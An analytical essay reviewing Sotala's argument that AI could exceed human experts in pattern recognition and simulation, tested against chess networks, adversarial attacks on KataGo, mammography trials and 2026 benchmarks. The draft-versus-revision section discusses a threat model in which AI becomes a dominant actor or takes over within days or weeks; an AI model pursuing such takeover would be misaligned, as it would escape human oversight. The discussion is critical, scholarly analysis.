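Many researchers have tried to train working memory. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed the results and found that people improved at the tasks they had trained on and at very similar ones. They found no convincing improvement in fluid intelligence or in skills such as reading and arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. That comparison is important because people who know they are getting special training may try harder on the final tests.

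One explanation is that working memory and good reasoning both depend on something else, such as the speed or reliability of the brain's basic processes, and that the first doesn't cause the second. If so, raising a person's score on a memory test would not improve her reasoning.

But the training may never have increased working memory. Trainees may have found tricks for the particular task, like S.F.'s running times, which didn't even help him remember letters. If ordinary training works the same way, its failure to improve reasoning is little evidence of what a larger working memory would do.

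## Sotala's argument that AI could exceed experts in both abilities

Psychologists have found no convincing way to enlarge a person's working memory, but engineers can change how much an AI system stores, how fast it runs and how it learns. Sotala argues that such changes could make AI better than human experts at both pattern recognition and simulation. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

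1. To be intelligent is to learn, from few observations, which actions best serve one's goals.
2. Human experts do this with mental representations, which they use to recognise situations and to simulate what could follow.
3. Machine learning gives AI systems models that play a similar part.
4. An AI system's expertise will therefore also depend on acquiring accurate models and using them in simulations.
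5. AI could run larger simulations than people can, and correct them more easily.
6. AI could also find subtler patterns and learn them faster.
7. AI could therefore become substantially better than human experts in many fields, and nobody can rule out that this would happen quickly.

Sotala tries to show that AI could exceed experts even with models roughly like their mental representations, if it could learn them faster and combine more of them at once. AI might also develop models unlike any that people have, but he sets this possibility aside as more speculative.

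### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they distilled from 70 others. Some of those list particular abilities. For example, 52 psychologists signed a statement that includes planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter leave such abilities out because they think these matter only as means to people's goals, and a machine might achieve its goals by other means.

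Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has four times the weight of one with a 12-bit program. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program.

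An agent that takes a long time to discover which actions bring reward will usually collect less of it, so the measure favours agents that learn from few observations. Sotala relates the measure to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. Bostrom distinguishes this from a speed superintelligence, which only thinks faster.

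The formula also sums over all environments, and most of them are nothing like an operating theatre or a negotiation, so a system could raise its score without getting better at surgery. An argument that AI could exceed surgeons therefore has to rest on what we know about expertise rather than on the definition.

### Larger simulations

Klein suspected that working memory limits people to mental simulations with about three moving parts and six steps. Sotala infers that a system with a larger working memory could build much more detailed simulations. When he wrote, computer models already handled thousands or tens of thousands of variables, but he expected that freely combining different kinds of models in one simulation would take considerably more memory and computing power.

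More variables help only if the system correctly models how they affect each other. Three variables form three pairs that might interact, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. A forecaster who gets many of those relations wrong may do worse than one who ignores most of them.

A case from Klein's book shows how much a small simulation can achieve. When Poland gave up socialism for a market economy, a professor predicted the results using only the rates of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, couldn't run a simulation, and mostly relied on their ideology. In the passage Sotala quotes in his draft, the professor expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had promised.

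Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth variable might make the next simulation considerably more accurate. He concludes that even a few more variables can bring large gains. But the professor did well because he chose the right three variables and knew how they were connected. If small simulations can be that good, a larger memory is less of an advantage than it first appears. Anyone can also explain a past error by adding a variable, so the fourth one would have to be tested on a new prediction.

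A simulation is easier to correct if its rules are explicit. In November 2014 a superforecaster, one of the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament, considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production. The country had large financial reserves, so it could tolerate low prices. It also needed money for social spending to support the monarchy, but its rulers might have thought that trying to control prices was futile. He concluded that the answer felt "no-ish, 80%", and he was right. Sotala takes this wording as a sign that the forecaster had no rules he could inspect and revise for working out how the factors influenced each other.

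An AI system would have such rules only if engineers built it to set out its simulation in a form that somebody can check. Running on a computer isn't enough, since no single weight in a neural network corresponds to the importance of Saudi Arabia's reserves.

### Several streams of attention

A person researching Saudi Arabia's budget can't study global oil demand at the same time, and may lose sight of the original question. Sotala proposes that AI could start a separate process for each subquestion while a main process combines the results.

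He illustrates this with LIDA, a computer model of the human mind by Stan Franklin and colleagues. It builds on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's proposal that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its parts. If LIDA were considering the Saudi question, one cycle would go roughly like this:

1. "Saudi Arabia" and "oil production" activate associations in memory, for example that oil prices affect the country's finances and that global demand affects oil prices. LIDA combines these into a model of the current situation.
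2. This model is too complex to process as a whole. Many small programs, called attention codelets, each promote one kind of information, and codelets with matching concerns form coalitions. One coalition might promote Saudi finances and another oil prices.
3. The coalitions compete, and LIDA broadcasts the winner's information to the rest of the system.
4. The broadcast activates suitable actions, and LIDA selects one, such as looking into Saudi finances. The result starts the next cycle.

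In Sotala's hypothetical AI, every coalition that passed some threshold, rather than a single winner, would get its own copy of the mechanisms that select and carry out actions. One stream would then investigate Saudi finances while another investigated oil prices, and both would add what they learned to a shared memory. A supervising stream would evaluate their progress and divide resources between them.

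He offers this only to make the idea of parallel attention a little more concrete, and doesn't claim that AI would work this way. He also points out that human forecasters did better in teams, even though each member had to read much of the same material and could share it only as fast as people can write and read.

The supervising stream would still have to decide which lines of research matter and what their results mean together, so AI with many streams would need good attention control too. If combining the results is a fifth of the work and only one process can do it, ten streams would finish about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of streams could be more than five times as fast. Extra streams also don't help if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

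### Subtler patterns and faster learning

Even a very large simulation is useless without patterns that predict how its parts behave. Sotala notes that AI systems had already found patterns that human experts would probably have missed. For example, men who "liked" a Facebook page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. One such "like" reveals little about a man, but a program can combine many weak cues.

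Sotala also argues that a field's validity depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork because they had almost no objective cues, until modern meteorological theory changed that. He suggests that a more capable system might similarly be better at predicting other things that people can hardly predict, such as the behaviour of individuals.

But meteorologists learned what to measure and why, as well as how to combine the old cues better. In the lens model, a new cue raises the highest accuracy that anyone can reach, while judging the same cues better only brings a forecaster closer to the existing limit. AI might also discover new cues, but it can't extract information that the available data don't contain. The history of weather forecasting gives us reason to keep looking for patterns in a field that seems random, though it doesn't give us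 reason to expect that one exists.

AI might also learn patterns faster. Piano teachers sometimes have students practise each hand separately, because playing with both at once would overload them. Sotala reasons that a system with a large working memory could learn much more complicated patterns all at once. It could also study everything it observes the way a chess student studies a grandmaster's game, by predicting what comes next and reviewing every error. People can do this only for a limited time because it is so tiring.

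The draft compares AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, the Go champion it beat in 2016. The program's versions had trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee had been a professional since 1995. Sotala writes that a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed could matter a great deal. But this comparison measures experience in years, and AlphaGo had played far more games than Lee could in a lifetime. The revised paper omits the comparison.

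### Beyond the human range

Sotala's evidence that a system could learn faster than people comes largely from differences between people. Some children learn an instrument much faster than others, and even within the top 1% in ability, people with higher scores tend to earn more doctorates and patents. If extra ability keeps helping across the whole human range, he argues, it may well continue to help beyond it.

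This is an extrapolation from small differences between brains of the same basic design. In people, working memory, attention and reasoning tend to vary together, so benefits that studies link to one may come from the others. Engineers could greatly improve one of these abilities in an AI system without improving the others, and we can't predict from the human data what that would achieve.

Sotala also argues from biology. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, the brain uses a lot of energy, neurons send signals slowly, and larger brains need a greater share of their volume for wiring. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the human level.

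This makes it unlikely that people are at the absolute limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above them. Evolution favors larger brains only while the benefits outweigh the costs, so brains may have stopped growing partly because the benefits were shrinking. Sotala accepts that returns probably start to diminish sharply at some point, and may have been diminishing all along.

Sotala argues that progress might not require enormous resources. He cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Large gains in ability therefore don't always require exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky also thinks size alone can't explain the difference in ability, because evolution can change brain size quickly and would have produced humans sooner if a bigger brain were enough. But the comparison doesn't show how long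 engineers would need to find equivalent improvements in software.

### Storage and working memory

Sotala himself warns that if engineers simulated a human brain on a computer, adding RAM, which holds the data a computer is currently using, would not give the simulated person more working memory, because her brain would still have the same structure. He cites a hypothesis that people differ in working memory partly because they differ in how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. If so, working memory would depend more on software than on hardware.

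In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) said that pattern recognition requires efficient and reliable indexing and retrieval, rather than raw speed, which engineers can always increase by running more processes in parallel. A program could store every recorded chess game and still fail to find the one that resembles the position on the board. Unsworth and colleagues also found that retrieval made the largest separate contribution to reasoning.

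Larger storage therefore doesn't guarantee larger simulations. A system also needs ways to select, retrieve and combine the relevant information. Sotala acknowledges that progress in simulation size will depend on both hardware and algorithms. This weakens the simple version of his argument, because although computers have more storage than people, the algorithms that would turn storage into something like working memory had not yet been developed when he wrote.

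### What the two abilities leave out

Sotala says only that expertise "might be roughly divided" into building mental representations and using them in simulations. He justifies this assumption partly by writing that nobody has presented a serious alternative account. That claim is too strong, because Dreyfus denied that experts need mental representations at all. Someone who accepts the division can still doubt that it covers everything experts do.

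Scientists, for example, have to choose which problems to work on. Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't face this choice in the same way, because its environment supplies the reward. A scientist's choice could be described as a prediction about which question will prove fruitful, but it may take decades to find out, and competent colleagues may disagree about what "fruitful" means.

Motor skill fits the scheme better. Sotala mentions a diver who learns that a certain bodily feeling is valuable and then tries to reproduce it. He compares this to a reinforcement-learning system that learns which situations are valuable and acts to bring them about. A violinist does something similar when she adjusts the pressure of the bow. But she learns from the feel of the string, and a system without a body or suitable sensors would lack that feedback, however good its models were.

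Experienced nurses and managers also know things about the people around them that they have never put into words. Sotala expects AI to learn much about social interaction from videos, forums, e-mail lists and guides to social skills. These sources cover a lot of behaviour, but they contain little that would explain why a particular colleague has gone quiet.

The argument can hold in some fields even if expertise involves more than pattern recognition and mental simulation. A system with no motor skill could still outperform every mathematician. In surgery, though, better recognition and simulation might make it an excellent adviser but not a better surgeon.

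The research on expertise is also strongest in chess, music and sport, where performance is easy to measure. Sotala says in a footnote that the AI methods of his time could truly master only fields with such clear criteria. Ericsson excluded many other jobs, including those of managers, teachers and engineers, from the fields suited to deliberate practice because they lack objective criteria. Sotala therefore has less evidence for his conclusions about such work than for his account of chess masters.

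### Does an unpredictable world limit AI?

Monica Anderson and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that the world's complexity limits how useful intelligence can be. With each further step a system tries to predict, the possibilities it has to consider multiply and small errors in its information grow. In a passage Sotala quotes in his draft, Lawrence compares perfect prediction to cutting metal with infinite precision, which no machine can do. He argues that past some point, more computing power no longer helps.

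Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but replies that people may be far below them. He also argues that AI wouldn't need a perfect plan. A chess master can't work out a win from the first move, but she beats a novice because she responds better to each new position. Similarly, AI could keep revising its plans as events unfolded.

This reply establishes only that superhuman ability is possible. The room for improvement must differ from field to field, and in some fields people may already predict nearly as well as possible. Constant revision also requires timely information. A chess player sees her opponent's move at once, but a government may learn only years later that a policy has failed. We also can't infer from this reply how fast AI could improve, since knowing how far away a limit is gives little indication of how long it will take to reach.

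### Can AI learn without acting?

Bill Hibbard considered explosive growth unlikely, drawing on Matt Mahoney's argument that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources. In Hibbard's view, a system must interact with the world to gain knowledge, and interaction takes time.

Sotala replies that a learner can also get feedback from records. Chess students check their guesses against printed games, and AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself, but spent little time playing humans. A system could test its predictions about people against recorded conversations, and the main delay would be in finding, downloading and processing them. He concedes that physics would probably require new experiments, but thinks that AI might gain enough capability from fields that don't need them.

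If Sotala is right, AI could learn some fields much faster than people do. His reply works best for predicting what people did. If a recorded negotiator makes a low offer and the other side walks out, a system can check whether it predicted the walkout, but it can't learn from the recording how the other side would have reacted to a higher offer. A chess program could play out the alternative, but here the system has to rely on its own model of people, and Sotala acknowledges that it would need outside data to check that model's accuracy. Recordings of many similar negotiations would help, but low offers may have come mostly from negotiators in a weak position, which would make the offers look worse than they were.

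### Can AI improve itself quickly?

Sebastian Benthall also argued against rapid growth in 2017, on the grounds that there are limits to what a system can gain by improving itself. Sotala mentions his paper in one sentence, alongside Hibbard's, and doesn't reply to it separately. Sotala's closest answer is that AI might first become very good at mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science. It could then write more efficient software, make better use of its hardware and run larger simulations.

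This could also be fast, since a system could do much of the work without waiting for new machines or experiments. But the argument only outlines how rapid growth could happen, without estimating how likely it is. Some algorithms leave little room for improvement. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that any method of sorting a list by comparing its items needs at least a certain number of comparisons in the worst case. More efficient software also doesn't supply missing facts about the world, so Sotala again has to assume that existing records contain enough of them.

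Sotala also leaves aside the specialised AI tools that people will have by the time anyone builds a general AI. People could use some of these tools to detect and respond to the general AI, so it would have to outperform experts who have them, which is harder than outperforming unaided experts.

### From the draft to the revised paper

Sotala posted a draft of the paper from before peer review. In the revised manuscript, which thanks two anonymous reviewers, he added the discussion of Legg and Hutter and made several claims more cautious:

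| Topic | Draft | Revised manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of prediction | In practice they hardly limit what AI could do | They are real, but AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence |
| Speed | AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks | Nobody can rule out significant capabilities "in a relatively brief time" |
| AI's models | Experts and AI systems both use mental representations, and there is strong reason to expect roughly human-like ones | AI's models share key features with people's, but are much more limited and may differ in various ways |

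The most important change concerns speed. In the draft, Sotala argued that a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible because he had found no practical minimum for the time AI would need. But failing to find a minimum is weak evidence that none exists. In the revision, he argues that speed depends on how soon better algorithms and hardware become available. He writes that progress could be very fast if a system with roughly human abilities needed only larger simulations and more streams of attention. It would be slower if further progress required new ideas.

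### Claims that later systems can test

Sotala gives no dates, but several of his claims are specific enough to compare with what AI systems have done since:

- **Mathematics.** He thought that a system trained on enough worked proofs and problem-solving methods might develop superhuman mathematical intuition. Theorem-proving programs of the time often knew which steps were valid but not which were worth taking, and he expected deep learning to help with that choice.
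- **Software security.** He grouped it with mathematics as a field that AI could master largely without interacting with the outside world. If he was right, AI should do well in both before it does well in fields that require new physical experiments.
- **Learning from very little data.** He suggested that AI might learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data" as well as from vast datasets. A fair test has to count everything a system learned before it saw the new task.
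- **Better forecasts.** He expected that AI with enough computing power could gain an advantage by considering many causes and perspectives at once. To test this explanation, researchers would have to give AI and skilled human forecasters the same information, then vary how many factors the system considers. A higher score alone could also come from better data or more consistent judgement.

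## Pattern recognition in AI systems compared with experts

Sotala expected deep learning to supply the intuition that older programs lacked. Knowing how a neural network learns a pattern that nobody has described to it helps us judge how far deep learning has done this.

Suppose a network is learning to predict the winner from a chess position. Its weights start out random, so one of its units may happen to respond slightly more when a king is shut in behind its own pawns. If the side with the shut-in king loses more often than the network predicts, training changes two things. Later layers come to count the unit's output more heavily against that side, and the unit's own incoming weights shift so that it responds more strongly to shut-in kings. After many such positions, it may have become a good detector. (Real networks usually spread a pattern over many units.)

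CHREST, the program that learns chess chunks, can store a new pattern within seconds, and from then on a position either matches it or doesn't. A neural network needs far more examples because each one changes its weights only slightly. But its patterns can match a position to a greater or lesser degree, and they can include relations such as threats, which CHREST cannot learn.

Some patterns that networks learn are familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examined the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers for many positions and tried to use them to predict features that human players have names for. This worked for many of the features, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The result shows that the network contains this information, but not that it uses the information to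 choose moves.

### Chess without search

The strongest chess programs combine a network with search, so we can't tell from their victories how much the network recognises on its own. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, left out the search. They took 10 million games people played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish does use search, and it spent a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which would have taken one processor about 24 years.

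The largest network, with 270 million weights, takes a position and one legal move as input and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. It divides the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 ranges and gives each a probability. If there were only three ranges, centred on 20%, 50% and 80%, it might give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for a queen capture. The expected chance of winning would then be 0.1 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%. The program calculates this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest result, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

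The program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Memorizing positions can't explain its puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. Stockfish, with the same twentieth of a second for each legal move, had a rating of 2713 against such opponents. With that gap, the weaker side can expect about 8% of the points. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop. People resign hopeless positions, while programs play on. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely. One would expect such mistakes from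 a player who recognises a promising queen capture but doesn't check for the bishop in the corner.

The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When several moves all lead to near-certain victory, it gives them nearly the same score, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers therefore consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%. The rating of 2895 includes some help from search, but only in those positions.

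A network without explicit search may still look ahead in some way. It processes a position layer by layer, and the researchers point out that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a calculation. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of weights the same, playing strength tended to rise up to about 16 layers and then levelled off. This could be because deeper networks can carry out a short internal calculation, or because they can recognise more complicated patterns.

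Later networks are stronger than earlier ones when playing without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, describes one that recognised a fortress, a position in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defence, and found the only move that held the draw. Ruoss and colleagues concede that this team's networks outperform their own at a similar size and with less computation, because of design choices specific to chess.

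*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another Leela network, which, playing without search, won all five of its games against a person rated above 2100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. If we ignore draws, a player 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time, and a player 400 points stronger would do so about 62% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues' rating, measured against many people, is better evidence.

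Chess thus supports Sotala on pattern recognition, at least in fast games and for average results from the same information. But Ruoss and colleagues' network learned its patterns from a program that searches. Pattern recognition can evidently store much of what search has found, but this doesn't show that the network could have found it alone.

### Teaching AlphaZero's patterns to grandmasters

A network might just recognise the usual patterns more reliably than people do, or it might also recognise some that no person knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns of the second kind. They proceeded roughly as follows:

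1. They let AlphaZero search from a position and recorded its preferred sequence of moves along with some worse ones.
2. They looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that came out higher along the preferred sequence than along the worse ones. Each such set of weights, most of them zero, was a candidate concept.
3. They found other positions in which the same weights separated the better sequence from the worse ones, and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if this student then did better on positions of the same kind that it hadn't seen.
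4. They tried to reconstruct the concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and discarded it unless AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction.

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and received new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

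| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still come out ahead. Players learn early not to make such trades, and Schut and colleagues suspect that people's ideas about what is relevant in a position keep them from considering some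 good plans.

The study is small, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster agreed with AlphaZero. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. To test this, the researchers would have needed some grandmasters to study random AlphaZero positions instead. They made that comparison with the artificial student, which improved much more with examples of a specific concept than with random positions, but not with people.

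AlphaZero also found its solutions by searching, so the grandmasters may have missed some because they calculated less rather than because they lacked a pattern. Still, they saw only four examples of each concept before the second test. If the gain is real, part of AlphaZero's advantage consists of patterns that experts can learn quickly from examples.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

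The patterns an AI system learns can also have gaps. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program steered the game toward an unusual position in which a group of KataGo's stones formed a ring, and KataGo failed to protect the group from capture.

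The attack could still beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions by training new attackers against them. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added more positions, a newly trained attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo searched much more. The repairs helped, since the original attack had been more successful. But the rings in the new games had different shapes inside, and the researchers judged all of them easy for a person to handle correctly.

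A person who understands that any completely surrounded group is in danger can apply that rule to a ring-shaped group, however odd it looks. KataGo had apparently learned something that works in nearly all ordinary games but fails on rings. It learned about some rings from extra examples, but not the general rule.

KataGo is still superhuman on average against opponents who play normally, but that average depends on which positions come up, and an opponent who looks for weaknesses can make a rare position common. People have blind spots too, as the Einstellung effect shows, but nobody has searched for them by training an opponent on millions of games against one grandmaster. Still, a grandmaster who lost twice to the same trick would probably anticipate the third attempt, while KataGo's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Calling a program "superhuman" is therefore safer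 where nobody benefits from its mistakes than in fraud detection or war, where opponents do.

### Mammograms

A program's average performance is more informative in medicine than in contests where an opponent can look for its weaknesses. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, breast screening and colonoscopy provide the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors, because researchers have tested it there in randomised trials.

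One of them, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, took place in Sweden's public screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to either this standard procedure or one with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how a program gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. To support their decisions, the radiologists in this group had the program's assessment as well as the mammograms.

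*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. They did 44% less reading, with no significant rise in false alarms. If every mammogram was read at least once, only about 12 in 100 were read a second time.

The trial, which measured outcomes in real patients, shows that the program recognised something useful, at least well enough to direct the second reader to the right images. But it compared radiologists who had the program with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't show what the program would have achieved alone.

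Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have harmed the patient. The panel saw a benefit here because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. A more direct measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and should become less common if a program helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier. The trial had 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but chance could explain the difference.

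Interval cancers also allow a comparison between the program and radiologists. When screening detects a cancer, a radiologist has usually noticed it, so a high score from the program shows only that the two agree. A high score for a woman whose cancer appeared later may mean that the program picked up a cue the radiologists missed. *Performance across different versions* looked back at past mammograms and found that the version used in MASAI had given its highest score, 10, to 45% of interval cancers. If only about one mammogram in eight gets this score, as in the trial, that is far more than chance would produce. But most women with a score of 10 have no cancer, so radiologists can't call all of them back for further tests.

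A newer version of the program gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Several programs performed about equally well on Norwegian data. Given a randomly chosen woman with cancer and another without, each program scores the woman with cancer higher about 92% or 93% of the time. The study suggests that this may be close to the best a program can do alone. If so, doing better would require new cues, such as those from a different kind of scan.

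Most diagnosis starts with questioning a patient rather than reading a standard image. The doctor has to decide which complaints matter and combine everything into a list of possible diseases and a plan. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a separate kind of task from spotting abnormalities. People now compare language models with physicians on this task, often using written cases. A written case gives both sides the same information, which makes the comparison fair, but its author has already decided what to include. If a model does better on such cases, it has recognised a disease from cues that somebody else collected. Only a test with patients can show whether it would have asked the right questions.

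### How much experience machines need

Each of these programs learned from far more cases than any expert could see. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on 10 million games, and AlphaZero played 44 million against itself. If a chess master has played and studied 50,000 games, AlphaZero learned from almost 900 times as many.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks on smaller sets of games. With 10,000 games, which a dedicated player might get through in several years, networks of seven million weights or more began to overfit, meaning they fitted the details of their training positions and did worse on new ones. With 100,000 games, they did not overfit. These networks also had much better feedback than any student gets, since Stockfish had evaluated every legal move, about 1,500 per game. By this standard, networks that learn chess from nothing learn much less from each game than people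 do.

A system that has already learned a great deal about other things might do better. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar situations. It has 135 small games played on 64-by-64 grids. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public and 110 are withheld for official tests and a competition. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. Later levels are harder puzzles that combine what the player has learned.

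*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the scoring works. The foundation counts how many actions a system takes to complete a level, compares that with the number a person needed on first playing the game, and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

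The human standard was at first the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later switched to the median player because it found that one lucky run could set the standard for a level, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation also let a level count for up to 115%, so efficient play on one level can now make up for poor play on another. The first scores in the table are therefore not strictly comparable with the last.

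| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | official | 0.37% |
| March, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | official, Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | official, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

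Much of the variation comes from what information the model retained. In July, the official harness, the software that passes information between a model and a task, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if the company hadn't developed them for the benchmark and offered them to all its customers.

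Both September results come from ARC Prize itself. *Openai's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning, so the same model can score 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. A person playing from notes alone would probably do worse too, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with human players, though the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

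Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is the best evidence so far for Sotala's suggestion that AI could learn from less data than humans need, but the evidence has three limits.

The people were all playing the game for the first time, so the result provides no evidence about whether a system could overtake someone with years of practice.

The score counts only actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can compute for any length of time between two actions without losing points. Counting actions is a reasonable way to measure learning from few observations, which is what Sotala had in mind, but it doesn't measure effort. The foundation spent about $19,000 on the 99.9% run.

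Most importantly, nobody counted what the model had learned before its first move. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games.

Results on Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games somewhat support that suspicion. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. But in another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his tests can't show what Anthropic trained it on. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it.

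A model that has practised on thousands of similar games and then needs few actions in a new one resembles a chess master who meets an unfamiliar opening. Its efficiency is useful but reflects prior experience, so it doesn't show whether the model would learn faster than a person who started with the same experience.

### Mathematics and open-ended research

Sotala expected AI to master mathematics and software security before fields that depend on new physical experiments. In the first two fields, a computer can produce feedback on its own by checking whether a step in a proof is valid or whether an attack on a program works.

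OpenAI stated in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, and it published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a network of points and lines stays connected whichever single line is removed, one can choose a set of closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. The claim that the problem is solved is OpenAI's own, but other mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the company or knowing how the model found it.

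AI research is useful for comparing AI with human experts because only some of its tasks can be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model can be trained. They then tested agents on research questions without such a measure.

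The questions came from two papers that other researchers had just submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers weren't public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission.

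The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also noted that its first hypotheses resembled their own initial ideas, so it apparently recognised which directions were promising.

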